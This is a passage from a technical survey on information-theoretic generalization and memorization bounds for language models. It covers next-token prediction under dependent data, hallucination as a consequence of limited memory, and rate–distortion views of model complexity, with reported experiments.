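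Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even when they had a hundred times more weights. Qiu and colleagues caution that part of this may come from the extra computation that larger models add to the encoding. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the code grew faster, and the guarantee was best after about one pass.

The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher it imitates. The code also never gets shorter, even when the student forgets something it learned earlier, so the student's shortest description may be much shorter than the code. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead uses a stand-in for the model that can be described briefly by which P of m concepts it uses. Specifying them takes at most P ln(em/P) nats, and the bound adds the measured difference in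 loss between the stand-in and the model.

### Next-token prediction from dependent text

Most of the theory in earlier sections assumes independent examples, but neighbouring tokens depend on each other. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, extend the mutual information bound to N independent sequences of T tokens. They assume that each token depends on at most the previous ρ tokens, that the model also reads ρ tokens, and that the model's weights and outputs are bounded. For outputs between −B and B and a vocabulary of d tokens, the bound is

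gap ≤ (2B(1 + 2ρ) + ln d) × √(τ I(S;W)/(2NT)).

The factor τ grows with the time it takes for the sequence's dependence on its past to fade. If this dependence fades slowly, NT tokens provide much less evidence than NT independent examples. The factor 1 + 2ρ appears because changing one token can affect the predictions of that token and the next ρ tokens.

The bound based on a compressed stand-in carries over as well. Kavian and colleagues build the stand-in by random projection and added noise, as Sefidgaran and colleagues did for convex problems. For weights of size C and a required margin θ between the right token and its closest rival, the resulting bounds on the gap grow as follows, up to constants:

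| Model | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Linear | (C²ρ³/θ²) × √(τ ln(dNT)/(NT)) |
| One self-attention layer | (C⁴ρ²/θ²) × √(τ ln(ρdNT)/(NT)) |

The margin makes the comparison lenient. A training token counts as an error unless its score exceeds every alternative's by at least θ/2, but a new token counts as an error only if some alternative's score exceeds its own by more than θ/2.

These formulas show how the guarantee scales but don't give usable numbers. With a context of ρ = 128 tokens and NT = 10⁹ training tokens, ρ²/√(NT) is 0.52 before the other factors are included. A refined version removes one power of ρ by measuring how quickly the whole recent history is forgotten. But the time needed to forget it also grows with ρ, because two histories can remain distinguishable until the last token on which they differ leaves the window.

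Kavian and colleagues also trained six-block transformers on short children's stories, with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens. Longer contexts lowered the test loss over most of this range but lowered the training loss more, so the gap between them widened. On hourly temperature readings from an electrical transformer, the test loss fell from 0.82 with 2 readings of context to about 0.73 with 32, then rose slightly, while the gap grew from about 0.07 to 0.17. In both experiments, the shortest context had the smallest gap and the worst predictions. These trends agree with the direction of the theorem, but they do not test the role of mutual information, which the experiments did not measure.

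### Limited memory and false facts

Some facts, such as telephone numbers, follow no rule that a model could learn, so it has to memorize them. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) ask what a model should do when it has too little memory to store them all. In their setup, a random n of u plausible claims are true. Training reveals K, the set of true claims, and the model must then give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. Its memory budget is I(W;K), the information its weights W contain about K. This is I(S;W) with K as the data S.

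Let μ_K be the distribution of the model's confidence on facts and μ_N its distribution on false claims. If the two are equal, the model needs no memory. As n grows and facts become a vanishing share of all claims, Guo and Li prove that the least memory needed per fact approaches

the minimum of KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits,

over all pairs of distributions that meet given limits on the average error for facts and for false claims. This is a rate–distortion theorem with two distortion limits.

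If the error is the negative logarithm of the confidence given to the right answer, the best strategy is to give every fact the same confidence x, give a share q of false claims that same confidence, and give the rest zero. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, the model cannot distinguish about one false claim in 1,000 from a fact. If 10,000 of 10¹³ possible identification numbers are true, about 10 billion false numbers get the same confidence as the true ones.

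No confidence threshold can separate these false claims from the facts. A model that gives yes-or-no answers can reject more of the false claims by forgetting some facts. With the same 10 bits, a model that forgets 10% of the facts accepts about one in 3,200 false claims. Rejecting every false claim would take unlimited memory, unless the model also rejected every fact.

The model's confidence depends on how much weight training gives to facts and false claims. If the two groups have equal weight, the best x in this example is 0.999. If every possible number had equal weight instead, only about one accepted number in a million would be true, and the best x would be about one in a million. The theorem therefore explains confident errors when training pushes the model to recognize its facts, but it does not imply that limited memory always makes a model overconfident.

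Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The transformers gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones, and the KL divergence between the two groups was about 12% above the minimum for the measured errors. When facts had little weight, both groups' scores spread out instead of concentrating at single values. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model, on 10,000 random numbers or book identifiers, changing only a small set of added weights. In 12 runs, the divergence was 14 to 22% above the minimum.

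The theorem shows that limiting I(S;W) has a drawback unrelated to the generalization gap. Here the information about the data is the knowledge the user wants, so a model with less of it makes more mistakes about facts it has already seen. Letting the model look facts up in an external database avoids the limit.

### The precision–complexity curve

The more loss we tolerate, the more coarsely we can describe a single trained network. We can treat this trade-off as a rate–distortion curve, in which the task is the source, a program or network is the reproduction, and its error is the distortion.

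For continuous weights, a natural code length comes from volume, the probability V(ε) that weights drawn at random from a prior have a loss within ε of the minimum. If a sender and receiver share a list of such draws, the sender can transmit the position of the first one that meets this threshold. This position averages 1/V(ε), so the message takes roughly log₂(1/V(ε)) bits.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use a theorem from singular learning theory, which studies models whose parameters are partly redundant. For small ε, and ignoring smaller terms,

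ln(1/V(ε)) ≈ λ ln(1/ε).

The learning coefficient λ is half the number of weights if every weight matters independently, and lower if some changes to the weights have no effect. If a model has two weights and one of them does nothing, λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

Farther from the minimum, the slope of the curve can vary with ε. In a simplified picture, a network consists of separate parts, each of which takes some number of bits to describe and reduces the logarithm of the error. As the tolerance tightens, the shortest description first adds the parts that give the largest reduction per bit. Parts that recognize common patterns are added before parts that store single examples because they help with more inputs. Training can follow a different order. For example, networks that learn modular addition often memorize their examples before they learn the general rule.

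To test the link with practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights until the loss rose by 0.5. They estimated λ separately by sampling weights near the trained ones from a Gibbs distribution and measuring the average increase in loss. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ, with an R² of about 0.98. Nobody knows the true λ of these models, so the agreement supports both measurements but does not show that either is exact.

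### Code length and dependence on the sample

If weights are drawn from the prior and accepted only when their loss is low enough, their distribution has a KL divergence of exactly ln(1/V(ε)) from the prior. When the loss is training loss, the set of acceptable weights changes with the data, and the average of ln(1/V(ε)) is an upper bound on I(S;W). When it is population risk, the set is the same for every sample from a given distribution. A network drawn from such a set with prior probability e^(−1,000,000) takes about a million nats to describe, but reveals nothing about the particular sample once the distribution is known.

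A long code is therefore not evidence of memorization. Qiu and colleagues trained models for one pass on 5 billion tokens and found that those trained on text had longer codes than those trained on images. Models trained on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn, had very short codes. Most of the code for text may describe the language rather than the sample. A short code does guarantee a small generalization gap, whatever it describes.

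Using a reference model in place of the true distribution of real text, Morris and colleagues found that as the amount of data increased, memorization of the sample grew until it filled the model's capacity, then fell as general patterns became more useful. This is the direction the theorems on rare conditions predict. But the reference model only approximates the true distribution, so their estimate of memorization is no longer guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound.

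Compression experiments also give upper bounds, but not lower bounds, on the minimum information needed to meet a risk limit. If a compressed learner has risk D and a code length of L nats, both averaged over a prior on distributions, the minimum I(S;W) at that risk is at most L. The minimum may be well below L even if no one has found a shorter code, because a better code or a different learner may exist. Ruling this out requires a lower bound that holds for every learner, like those for rare conditions and random facts. Deriving one for natural text would require knowing its distribution, which nobody does.
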